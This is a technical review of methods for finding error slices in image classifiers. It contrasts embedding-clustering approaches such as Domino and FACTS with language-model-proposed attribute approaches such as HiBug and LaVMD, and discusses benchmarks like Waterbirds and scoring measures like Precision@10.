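# Language-model-proposed attributes versus embedding clustering for finding where image classifiers fail

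## What is being compared, and how the comparisons are scored

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of test pictures it gets right. A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail often on a particular kind of picture, especially if that kind is rare and so barely affects the average. An error slice is a group of inputs that share a property a person could describe and on which the model does markedly worse than it does overall. Slice discovery is the search for such groups in data where nobody has labelled them.

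Most methods for finding where image classifiers fail belong to one of two families. Methods in the first collect the classifier's mistakes, group similar ones together and then try to describe each group. Methods in the second start with a list of attributes (lighting, background, pose), often written by a language model, and check the classifier's accuracy on each. It is hard to settle by experiment which family works better, because the result depends on what kind of failure the test contains and on what counts as finding it.

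### Backgrounds instead of birds

The usual example is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. A classifier can therefore be very accurate on these images using only the background.

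*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) trained an ordinary network on these images and measured its accuracy on each group. The network correctly classified 99.4% of landbirds on land and 96.1% of waterbirds on water, but only 83.2% of landbirds on water and 75.0% of waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy, weighted by group size, was about 98%. The 75.0% is its worst-group accuracy, which researchers try to raise when they repair such a model.

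Researchers choose how much worse a group must do to count as an error slice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires accuracy at least ten points below the rest of the data. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) requires an error rate at least 10% above that of the whole class, and *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) requires accuracy 0.2 below overall accuracy. For the network above, waterbirds on land meet all three criteria. Landbirds on water, whose accuracy is about 15 points below average, meet the first two but not the third.

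The cause in Waterbirds is a spurious correlation, a link between a class and an irrelevant feature that a classifier learns to rely on. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for such a correlation. The feature must be easier to learn than the class, and a single class must make up at least a share β of the images with that feature, where β is typically 0.7 or more in the paper's experiments. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of land scenes contain a landbird and 85% of water scenes contain a waterbird, so both backgrounds meet the second condition.

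### Two orders of work

Both families rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, chosen so that similar items lie close together. CLIP, a model from 2021, places images and text in one shared space. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that models of this type learn from images paired with matching descriptions. Training adjusts two functions, one for images and one for text, until the distance between a picture and a phrase reflects how close they are in meaning. Researchers can then use a phrase to find matching pictures, or a cluster of pictures to find a matching phrase.

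Data-first methods, of which Domino is the best known, group or caption the classifier's errors and then describe the groups. Chen and colleagues call this "slice-then-tag". Their HiBug2 is an attribute-first, or "tag-then-slice", method. It names attributes such as "object pose", tags every image for each attribute ("standing", "lying down"), and looks for tags or combinations of tags with high error.

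The order matters because each has a characteristic weakness. A data-first method can return a group that nobody anticipated, but a person or a captioning model must then work out what its images have in common, and sometimes they share nothing that can be named. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and say the cause is embedding spaces that mix many attributes together. An attribute-first slice already has a description, but the method can find only failures whose attributes are on its list. Yenamandra and colleagues point out that the feature behind a failure may be unknown beforehand or may not match any clean human concept.

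Mixed methods try to get around this by showing the language model text drawn from the data before it proposes anything. LADDER takes the average embedding of the images a classifier got right in a class, subtracts the average of those it got wrong, and retrieves the 200 caption sentences closest to the difference. For waterbirds, these sentences describe gulls and ducks on the ocean. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without the images, and suggests attributes the classifier may depend on. LADDER then scores every image against each suggested attribute and checks whether the error rate is higher on images without it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. Its language model writes some hypotheses from the task description alone and others from captions of image regions.

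### Where the right answers come from

To say that a method found a failure, experimenters need a list of failures to check against. They get that list in three ways, and a score means something different in each case.

A planted failure is one the experimenters caused by building or resampling the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues plant failures by making a subclass rare (1% to 10% of its class), by tying the class to another variable, or by corrupting the labels of one subclass. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) also generate the images, which show coloured squares, circles and text on plain backgrounds. They mislabel chosen combinations during training, then verify that the network scores near zero on those combinations and about 99% on everything else.

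Known natural failures are ones that nobody built in and that people had documented and labelled before the test. In the medical example, classifiers learn to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. They then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

An open-ended search for natural failures starts without a list of known failures. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes running Domino on an off-the-shelf ResNet18, a common small image network, to find where it fails to recognise cars. The search returned groups that looked like car interiors and racecars. Both are plausible, but there was no list to check them against and no way to tell what the search had missed.

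Eyuboglu and colleagues note that a network with a planted failure can have other weaknesses too. A method that misses the planted failure may therefore get no credit for finding another that is equally real. To address this, they added simulated classifiers whose remaining errors fall at random. Konforti and colleagues found an unplanted failure in a dataset they had built, where a network kept reading a right-hand 3 as a 2. Chen and colleagues are more sceptical and argue that error slices have no ground truth, because different people would define and label attributes differently for the same images.

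A handful of datasets recur in these comparisons.

| Dataset | Task | Listed error slices | Origin of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Sum | Add two handwritten digits, each 0 to 3 | (1,1) not in red; (2,2) | Planted, constructed images |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Landbirds on water; waterbirds on land | Planted, constructed images |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Outdoor cats; indoor dogs | Planted, resampled photographs |
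| NICO++ | Six classes in six contexts | 30 class-and-context pairs | Planted, resampled photographs |
| CelebA | Hair colour, or sex | Blond men, plus a group of women when the task is sex | Known natural |
| NIH chest X-rays | Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung without a chest tube | Known natural |

In MNIST-Sum, Konforti and colleagues colour red 225 of the 250 training images of the digit pair (1,1), and keep only 25 images of (2,2), while most other pairs have 250. These planted flaws are severe enough that an ordinary network gets every (2,2) image wrong. MetaShift uses real photographs in artificial proportions, with 745 indoor cats to 150 outdoor ones and the reverse for dogs. For NICO++, Yenamandra and colleagues resample the images so that each context predicts its class 75%, 90% or 95% of the time.

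Waterbirds exists in more than one version. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the official split as 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, and notes that the training and test sets are imbalanced differently. Konforti and colleagues merged the official validation and test images and resampled them to keep the training correlation, which left 3,696 images, including 155 landbirds on water and 44 waterbirds on land. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses Waterbirds and CelebA as benchmarks and adds a run on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

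CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, needs the most care because two papers can use it for different tasks with different error slices. Yenamandra and colleagues, like Ghosh and colleagues, have the classifier predict blond hair, and the problem is that only about 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Konforti and colleagues have it predict sex instead, with blond men as one error slice. Their text names women with heavy makeup as the other, but their accuracy table divides women by lipstick, and the classifier does worse on women without it. Their ordinary network scores 95.6% on blond men and 98.9% on other men, a gap too small to make an error slice under any of the thresholds above, so a listed slice is not always one where the model being tested fails badly.

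### Severity is not recovery

The simplest score for a search is the average error rate of the slices it returns. This measures how severe those slices look, but not whether they correspond to real, describable failures or how many such failures the search missed.

Plumb and colleagues point out that a random handful of misclassified images has a 100% error rate but nothing in common. They add that even when the images in a group share a property, the group's error rate can mislead. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method built to return errors can return only the other 10%, and a reader will conclude that the classifier fails on every picture of a zebra with a person.

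Attribute-first methods are less exposed to this, since a tag includes correctly classified images as well as misclassified ones. But they test many combinations of attributes, and HiBug2 keeps any combination that covers at least ten images. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, roughly that of the ResNet18 in Chen and colleagues' repair experiment, about 5% of random draws of ten images would have accuracy at least 0.2 below average by chance. This happens much less often in larger groups, so the risk is mostly limited to the smallest slices.

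### Precision@10 and matched group frequency

Most controlled comparisons score recovery, and the common measure is Precision@10. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced it, Yenamandra and colleagues wrote the version below, and Konforti and colleagues adopted that version. Let $s_1,\dots,s_l$ be the true slices and $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_m$ the found ones. The method ranks images by how strongly they belong to each found slice, and $x_{j1},\dots,x_{j10}$ are the top ten for slice $\hat s_j$. The match between a true and a found slice is the share of those ten that belong to the true one:

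$$P_{10}(s_i,\hat s_j)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[x_{jr}\in s_i]$$

Each true slice then takes its best match, and the score averages over true slices:

$$\text{Precision@10}=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max_{1\le j\le m}P_{10}(s_i,\hat s_j)$$

Suppose the best slice found for landbirds on water has nine such images in its top ten, and the best slice for waterbirds on land has five. The score is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. Yenamandra and colleagues argue for using the top ten because ten images are enough to represent a failure and few enough for a person to look at.

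Matched group frequency (MGF) keeps the same matching but looks at the whole found slice. With $\alpha(i)$ as the index of the best match for $s_i$,

$$\text{MGF}=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{|\hat s_{\alpha(i)}\cap s_i|}{|\hat s_{\alpha(i)}|}$$

A slice whose top ten are perfect and whose other 400 images are a jumble scores well on Precision@10 and badly on MGF.

A found slice can have a high MGF for a group but cover little of it. One with 12 images, all landbirds on water, has a perfect MGF for that group but contains only 8% of it. Konforti and colleagues concede that the measure may favour many small, compact slices, but argue that small slices can isolate distinct failures inside a broad group. Coverage is harder to score because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a method may split one true slice into three or merge two into one, so recall depends on the rule for what counts as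 a match. Plumb and colleagues let several found slices jointly cover a true one. Their discovery rate is the share of true slices covered in this way, and their false discovery rate is the share of found slices that belong to no true slice. They draw their own images because calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's failures.

Precision@10 has no counterpart to that false discovery rate. Its formula takes the maximum over a method's slices, so slices that match no true one do not lower the score. Scoring uses the list of true slices to pick the best match, but a user without that list would have to read through all the method's slices. Yenamandra and colleagues recognized part of this problem and added a separate measure of whether the useful slices appear near the top of the output.

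### How the number of slices moves the score

Taking the maximum also rewards methods that return more slices. In the resampled Waterbirds set, landbirds on water are 155 of the 3,696 images (4.2%), and ten images drawn at random will include three or more of them about 0.7% of the time. A method that returned 4 random slices would therefore reach a match of 0.3 on that group about 3% of the time, while one that returned 1,000 would almost always reach it. The 1,000 slices would also nearly always include one with at least two waterbirds on land in its top ten, so the method's Precision@10 would nearly always be at least 0.25, the average of 0.3 and 0.2.

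Real slices are neither random nor independent. Attribute slices overlap heavily (for example, "white and sitting" shares images with "white"), so a thousand of them give far fewer than a thousand separate chances. The calculation gives a sense of scale and should not be used to correct any published score. Published slice counts do differ by that much, though. Konforti and colleagues gave Domino 4 slices on Waterbirds, while Yenamandra and colleagues set FACTS to 36 per class. Chen and colleagues report 1,086 error slices for one ResNet18 that distinguishes five kinds of bear. On the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices and GH-ESD produced 102.

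Scores also depend on how common the true slice is. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the resampled set but 11% of the official test set (642 of 5,794 images), where four random slices would reach 0.3 on them about 31% of the time. A method that groups only misclassified images starts with a larger advantage. The ordinary network's group accuracies imply about 84 errors in the resampled set, about 26 of them landbirds on water, so ten errors picked at random would include three of these on average. CB-SLICE also groups only errors, though it uses specially designed networks for which the corresponding share is between a quarter and a third. Konforti and colleagues think that working only on errors likely explains its lead. Such differences make scores hard to compare across papers. Domino scores 1.0 on Waterbirds in the FACTS paper and 0.53 on the ordinary network in the CB-SLICE paper, but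 the two papers use different networks and different mixes of images.

Precision@10 also poses a problem for attribute-first methods in particular, because it assumes that a method can rank images by how strongly they belong to a slice. Clustering methods usually supply such a ranking, but a HiBug2 slice is an unranked set of images that share certain tags. If a scorer picks ten members at random, the expected match is the true group's share of the whole slice, which is what MGF measures. The published numbers fit this reading. On Waterbirds with the ordinary network, HiBug2 scores 0.25 on both measures, while Domino scores 0.53 on Precision@10 and 0.05 on MGF. Domino scores higher on Precision@10 because it puts its clearest examples first, which HiBug2 cannot do.

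Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method by asking a vision-language model whether an image region fits a hypothesis and converting its scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

This makes it possible to rank images by a named hypothesis, so its top ten are well defined. The cutoff drops to the slice's size when it has fewer than ten images, so a slice of three needs only three hits for a perfect match.

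## How methods that start from the model's errors work

Domino needs a set of labelled images and the classifier's prediction for each, but no access to the classifier's internals. It embeds the images, clusters them taking the errors into account, and then looks for a phrase that fits each cluster. Two of the other methods below are older than Domino and the rest are newer, but nearly all can be explained as changes to one of these steps.

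### Domino step by step

Domino first computes a CLIP embedding for every image. Eyuboglu and colleagues compress each embedding to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most and speeds up the next step.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the images as a blend of clusters and estimates the properties of each. A cluster $S_j$ has a centre and a spread in embedding space. It also has two sets of proportions, one for the true labels of its images and one for the classifier's predictions. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. Fitting adjusts the clusters to maximise

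$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The weight γ controls how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary clustering by appearance, and larger values make images with the same kind of error more likely to share a cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10.

Suppose the classifier misses a car that could belong to either of two clusters, both 90% cars. The classifier predicts "not a car" for 80% of the first cluster and 10% of the second. With an error weight of γ = 1, the error terms favour the first cluster by a factor of 8. With γ = 10, the factor is 8 to the tenth power, or about a billion, but a log-likelihood difference of only 0.16 per dimension across 128 dimensions is enough to cancel it. The errors therefore need a heavy weight. The simpler approach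 of appending each image's loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) to its embedding often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

Domino fits 25 clusters to all the images, including those the classifier got right, so it keeps only the clusters where the proportions of true labels and predicted labels differ most.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase $t$ whose embedding best matches the difference:

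$$\arg\max_{t}\; z_t^{\text{text}}\cdot\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

The subtraction removes what all cars have in common, so the matching phrase can be "interior" rather than just "car". The phrases come from a list prepared in advance. For ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, the list consists of "a photo of ..." completed with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For celebrity faces, a language model filled in the blanks in thirty templates.

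In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues planted a failure by resampling CelebA so that neckties and eyeglasses were correlated, then training a necktie detector on it. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of people without a tie, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, almost all of people with glasses and no tie, and its phrases described them correctly. The top ten images all belonged to the planted slice.

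### Domino's own test in 2022

In the full evaluation, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained classifiers for 1,235 settings with planted failures, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino recovered the slice in only 36% of these settings, but that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The Domino paper also reports that the method produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. The detailed results cover only the photographs and count synonyms as correct. The right name ranked first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of slices caused by a correlation and 39.0% of slices with corrupted labels. Even the top ten suggestions often left it out, including it for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% of these slices, respectively.

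Domino attributes much of its success to embeddings that combine images and text. Stanford AI Lab reports that these beat image-only embeddings by at least 9 points of Precision@10. On photographs, however, they did so only with simulated classifiers. With trained classifiers, CLIP's image-text embeddings did no better than those from BiT, a large network that learned from images alone, and both beat the classifier's own last-layer features by nearly 15 points. For photographs, then, the evidence favours using a large general-purpose embedding, with text useful mainly for naming the slice.

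The clustering step did best on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, where its Precision@10 of 0.639 was slightly more than double that of the next-best method. On correlation slices it did worse than a baseline that uses no embedding and only sorts images by true class and predicted class, into the cells of a confusion matrix. When a correlation is strong, most of the errors in a cell may already come from the same slice.

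Waterbirds is also a correlation problem. Judging from the ordinary network's group accuracies in Konforti and colleagues' resampled set, about 62% of misclassified landbirds are on water and about 26% of misclassified waterbirds are on land. Picking ten random images from each of these two misclassified groups would score about 0.44 on average, while Domino scores 0.53. A method's score on Waterbirds means little unless it is well above this random baseline.

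### Other ways to find the groups

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue for clustering the classifier's own features, as their method GEORGE does. A classifier's prediction depends only on the features in its last hidden layer. If two kinds of image within a class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ at least partly, so clustering may be able to separate the two kinds of image.

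GEORGE reduces these features to a few dimensions and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small groups, where the classifier frequently does badly, so GEORGE makes more clusters than it needs and filters out the spurious ones. It then trains a new classifier to do well on the cluster where it does worst, since the aim was to fix failures as much as to find them.

Spotlight also uses the last hidden layer, but does not divide all the images into clusters. Instead, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region where the loss is high. With $x_i$ as the features of image $i$ and $\ell_i$ as its loss, the region has a centre μ and a tightness τ, and each image gets a weight that falls with distance from the centre:

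$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i\ge S,\qquad k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right)$$

The minimum size S stops the region from shrinking onto a few examples with very high loss. For images, Spotlight sets S to 2% of the data, because much smaller regions showed no visible pattern and much larger ones were too broad. To find another region, Spotlight lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

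On a classifier that predicts gender from faces, Spotlight's first three regions held profile views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. The next two held Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. GEORGE's worst clusters on the same classifier shared a label but mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions. This comparison was made by eye, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. It does illustrate a structural difference, because a Spotlight region can include images from different classes. On ImageNet, one region contained green plants, often with an animal hidden among them.

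PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, compresses the classifier's last hidden layer to two numbers per image, on the reasoning that clustering is easier in few dimensions. It adds the classifier's confidence as a third number and clusters the images on all three. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a tiny cluster containing only errors does not automatically come first.

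In tests by Plumb and colleagues on generated images of shapes, PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted failures, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. On photographs, with a more lenient rule for counting a match, PlaneSpot found 48%, Domino 38% and Spotlight 14%. Plumb and colleagues think Domino did better than Spotlight on photographs partly because of its use of CLIP, which probably suits photographs better than coloured squares.

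FACTS makes a bigger change by clustering the outputs of a second network instead of those of the classifier under test. An ordinary network can memorise the exceptions in its training data. On the most biased version of NICO++, its training accuracy differed by only 0.001 between images that fit the correlation and images that break it. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore train the second network with heavy weight decay, a penalty that limits how complicated a rule it can learn. This network mostly learns the shortcut, and the gap rises to 0.23. They try several penalty strengths and keep the one that makes the network's confidence in the right answer vary most among images of the same class.

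FACTS then fits a separate mixture model for each class, using CLIP embeddings and the second network's full set of output scores. Domino and FACTS both scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. On the three versions of NICO++, which have five exceptions per class, FACTS scored 0.56 to 0.62 and Domino 0.24 to 0.27. Most of that gain comes from the amplified outputs, since FACTS scored 0.58 with those alone and 0.38 with CLIP alone. Even so, on the most biased version, the best-matching FACTS slices recovered an average of only 34% of each true slice, compared with 15% for Domino.

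Because of amplification, a FACTS slice may show images that a network trained on this data could get wrong but that the classifier under test handles well, so a user has to check the classifier's accuracy on each slice. FACTS also looks only for correlations and leaves failures from mislabelled or ambiguous images to later work.

### Making coherence part of the search

All these methods hope that images close together in an embedding will also share something a person can name. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure closeness within the slice and optimise it directly. They link every image to its nearest neighbours in embedding space, with $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is among the neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is the average number of links per image that stay inside it:

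$$MC(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in\hat S}q_{ij}$$

A slice of 100 images with 600 links among them has a compactness of 6. Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j q_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

The first term favors images with high loss, the second favors choosing images that are linked to each other, and the constraint limits the slice to a fraction α of the data. The highest-weighted images form the slice. As with Spotlight, the user can remove the slice and run the search again to find another.

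Yu and colleagues compared four methods by Precision@10, expressed as a percentage, on 886 settings from dcbench, a public benchmark from the Domino team.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Slices with corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD scores about 9 to 11 points higher than Domino. It also has the highest compactness, but it is designed to optimise compactness, so the precision scores are better evidence. PlaneSpot is last in every column here, although it came first in the tests its inventors designed. The comparison does not include FACTS.

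On the full CelebA dataset, MCSD and Domino each found a slice of blond people on which the classifier had low accuracy, 33.8% for MCSD's slice and 34.6% for Domino's. The sampled images from MCSD's slice were all of men, while those from Domino's included women, so MCSD's slice would be easier to name.

### Mining captions instead of clustering

Bias-to-Text does without clusters. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run a captioning model on the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, and a keyword extractor picks out the common terms. Many of these will be useless, since captions of misclassified waterbirds naturally mention birds. Bias-to-Text therefore scores each keyword $a$ by comparing its CLIP similarity to the wrong and the right predictions in that class:

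$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's embedding and those of the images. Suppose "forest" has similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.25 to three misclassified waterbirds, and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.22 to three that the classifier got right. The averages are 0.25 and 0.22, so the score is 0.03. If "bird" averages 0.27 for both groups, it scores zero and the method discards it.

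In the real Waterbirds data, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "species" and "bird" scored near zero. Two cosine similarities cannot differ by more than 2, so the published scores must have been scaled up, probably by 100. On that scale, the invented "forest" example above would score 3.

Kim and colleagues support the score by showing that it tracks how badly the classifier does on images that resemble a keyword, with a correlation of −0.95 for the waterbird keywords. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score and their accuracy measure are almost bound to agree. The accuracy measure ranks images by CLIP similarity to the keyword and measures how well that ranking separates right from wrong predictions. The score measures nearly the same thing using the same similarities.

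The keywords are more convincing. For blond people, Bias-to-Text returned "man", the group on which the classifier was known to fail. On ImageNet, it returned "flower" for ants that the classifier mistook for bees. On photographs of household objects from around the world, it returned "cave" for wardrobes, because wardrobes in low-income homes often stood in dark rooms. These words came from captions of the misclassified images, so they weren't limited to a prepared list of phrases, as Domino's output is. Bias-to-Text can still find a relevant property only if the captioning model includes it in the captions.

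### The case for starting without a list

The main argument for starting from the model's errors is that a search through listed attributes misses failures tied to attributes nobody listed. D'Eon and colleagues make this point about tests on labelled groups, and Plumb and colleagues add that such labels are much rarer in practice than in research benchmarks.

Both arguments predate the use of language models to write such lists, which affects how much weight they carry now. The failures that d'Eon and colleagues call hard to anticipate include particular ages, poses, backgrounds and lighting conditions, which a language model would list. Their results provide better examples. When they ran Spotlight on a program that rates product reviews as positive or negative, one region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently rated negative. Somebody testing an English-language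 model might well overlook language as an attribute. Tests with MCSD similarly showed that a hair-colour classifier did worse on non-blond women photographed in a twentieth-century style.

These methods still depend on earlier choices, such as the choice of embedding. An embedding that places two kinds of image close together will hide the difference between them, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may make some groups harder to find. However, the user does not have to name possible causes in advance, which is an advantage when the cause of a failure is strange.

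### Mixed clusters and names that do not fit

The best-documented weakness is that one cluster often contains several failures. Plumb and colleagues tested four methods and found that this merging explained a significant part of the failures each one missed. Every method also found a smaller share of the failures as the number per classifier rose from one to three. Earlier tests mostly used classifiers with one failure, and real classifiers probably have more than three, so the methods are likely to do worse in practice than they did in those tests.

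Merging also makes the description less accurate. Domino names a slice from its average embedding, and the average of car interiors and racecars may be closest to a phrase that fits neither. Some clusters have no common theme. In the search for car failures mentioned earlier, five of the six slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues show had a clear subject, such as police vehicles or vintage trucks, and the sixth had none.

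They advise lowering γ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier performs too well on them. This is reasonable, but the user has to tune the method by eye. Their demonstrations use weights of 20 and 40, while the paper uses 10. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) call the setting hard to tune and propose a method without it.

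They define a coherent slice as one whose errors have the same cause in the training data. For each test image, they estimate how much its loss would change if each training image were removed, and they cluster images with similar patterns of influence. In the simplest case, where only the last layer counts, the similarity of two images is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;x^{\top}x'$$

where $y$ is the true label written as a vector of zeros and a one, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the last-layer features. The first product is large when the classifier errs in the same direction on both images, and the second when their features are alike. Domino balances these two considerations with γ, whereas here the balance follows from the mathematics. The method needs access to the training data and the network's internals, however, and two errors with the same cause need not share anything a person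 would notice.

Konforti and colleagues object to the descriptions more than to the clusters. CLIP or a captioning model can describe what the images look like, but neither has any connection to how the classifier reached its answer, so a plausible description may not name the cause of the errors. Their method, CB-SLICE, uses networks that first predict named concepts and then derive the class from them. It clusters the errors by these concept predictions and describes each cluster with the concepts that most affect which images belong to it. The descriptions are therefore based on the network's own computation, but the method cannot be applied to an ordinary classifier and requires a list of concepts before training.

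## How methods that start from named attributes work

Like CB-SLICE, attribute-first methods start from a list of attributes, but they use it to label pictures, so they work on an existing classifier. Whether they find a failure depends mostly on whether the list includes the right attribute.

A language model usually writes the list of attributes, and the methods differ in how much information it is given first. HiBug gives it one question about the task, while LADDER gives it 200 sentences selected with the help of the classifier's mistakes. If the language model lists "water" after being given sentences about ducks on the ocean, much of that result is evidence for the step that selected the sentences. Strictly, a language-model proposal is an attribute that the model generates from general knowledge of the task, without being given anything from the data.

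### Proposals from the task alone

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) describes the simplest version, in which the user asks ChatGPT for attributes that suit the task. For a classifier that detects lipstick, the researchers asked, "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" ChatGPT returned ten attributes with several possible values, such as hair colour and face shape, and ten yes-or-no attributes, such as tattoos and glasses. The list included gender, which was the important attribute because the researchers had trained the classifier on data that linked lipstick with being female.

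ChatGPT names the attributes but has no access to the images, so HiBug gets the possible values from BLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Because querying BLIP about every image would be slow, HiBug clusters the images and queries it only about representative ones. The answers become the permitted values. BLIP then assigns every image one of these values for each attribute, producing a table with a row for each image and a column for each attribute.

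HiBug can group images by a single value, such as "young", or by the whole row. One published slice consists of young, white, blonde women with serious expressions and no makeup. Grouping by whole rows is fast because each image falls into exactly one group, but the groups can be tiny. In one timing run, HiBug sorted 20,000 images into 4,536 combinations, an average of about 4.4 images each if every combination occurred.

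HiBug also suggests a cause for each low-accuracy slice. It reports a rare case if few training images match the description, and a spurious correlation if the classifier gives the same answer for most images with the attribute, for example "no lipstick" for at least 70% of men. Few men wear lipstick, so even a perfect classifier would probably meet the second condition. The condition is therefore informative only for slices already known to have low accuracy.

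LaVMD, the method in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), asks a language model for image descriptions instead of attributes. Llama 2, a language model with downloadable weights, describes pictures likely to come up in the task, and a keyword extractor picks words from these descriptions to use as candidate attributes.

LaVMD then tests the attributes on sentences, without any labelled images. To make this possible, it trains a small network called an adapter to turn CLIP's embedding of an image into the features the classifier computes for the same image. With $f(x)$ as the classifier's features, $h(x)$ as CLIP's embedding and $T$ as the adapter, training minimises

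$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\lvert f(x)-T(h(x))\rvert$$

This requires images but no labels. Because CLIP places text and images in one space, LaVMD can pass a sentence's embedding through the adapter to the classifier's last layer, which classifies the sentence as if it were an image. CLIP's text and image embeddings sit in somewhat different regions of that space, so LaVMD first subtracts the average text embedding from each text embedding and the average image embedding from each image embedding.

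For each class $y$ and attribute $a$, LaVMD calculates an error gap:

$$\Delta(y,a)=\text{error}(y\text{ with }a)-\text{error}(y)$$

LaVMD builds its sentences from CLIP's 80 standard templates. Suppose the classifier gets 30 of 80 sentences about blond men wrong, and 6 of 80 about blond people in general. The error rates are 0.375 and 0.075, and the gap of 0.30 would rank "man" high among the attributes suspected of causing errors.

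Methods that start from named attributes can test a combination of attributes that never occurs in the validation images. When Jiang and colleagues removed every landbird on water and every waterbird on land from the Waterbirds validation set, LaVMD's score did not change, while Domino's fell.

LaVMD's drawback is that it tests a stand-in for the classifier. Even with the best settings tried for each dataset, the stand-in's accuracy on a group of sentences differed from the classifier's accuracy on the matching images by an average of 3.6 percentage points on CelebA, 5.2 on Waterbirds and 17.6 on NICO++. Jiang and colleagues also found that some attributes with large gaps did not correspond to low accuracy on real images. For blond hair, the suspected attributes included "blue" and "grin", which could be real failures or noise.

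### Showing the model pairs of images

HiBug2, which shares two of HiBug's three authors, criticizes HiBug for using attributes that mostly describe the main object and for tagging images inconsistently. On a human-pose task, the age tags included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices. The first criticism is only partly fair, since ChatGPT's list for one of the original HiBug tasks included photo background, lighting and time of day.

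Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers and sorted common errors into two types. Some come from the data, such as rare cases and spurious correlations. Others come from the difficulty of the task, such as hidden or very small objects. HiBug2 uses a different way of asking about each type.

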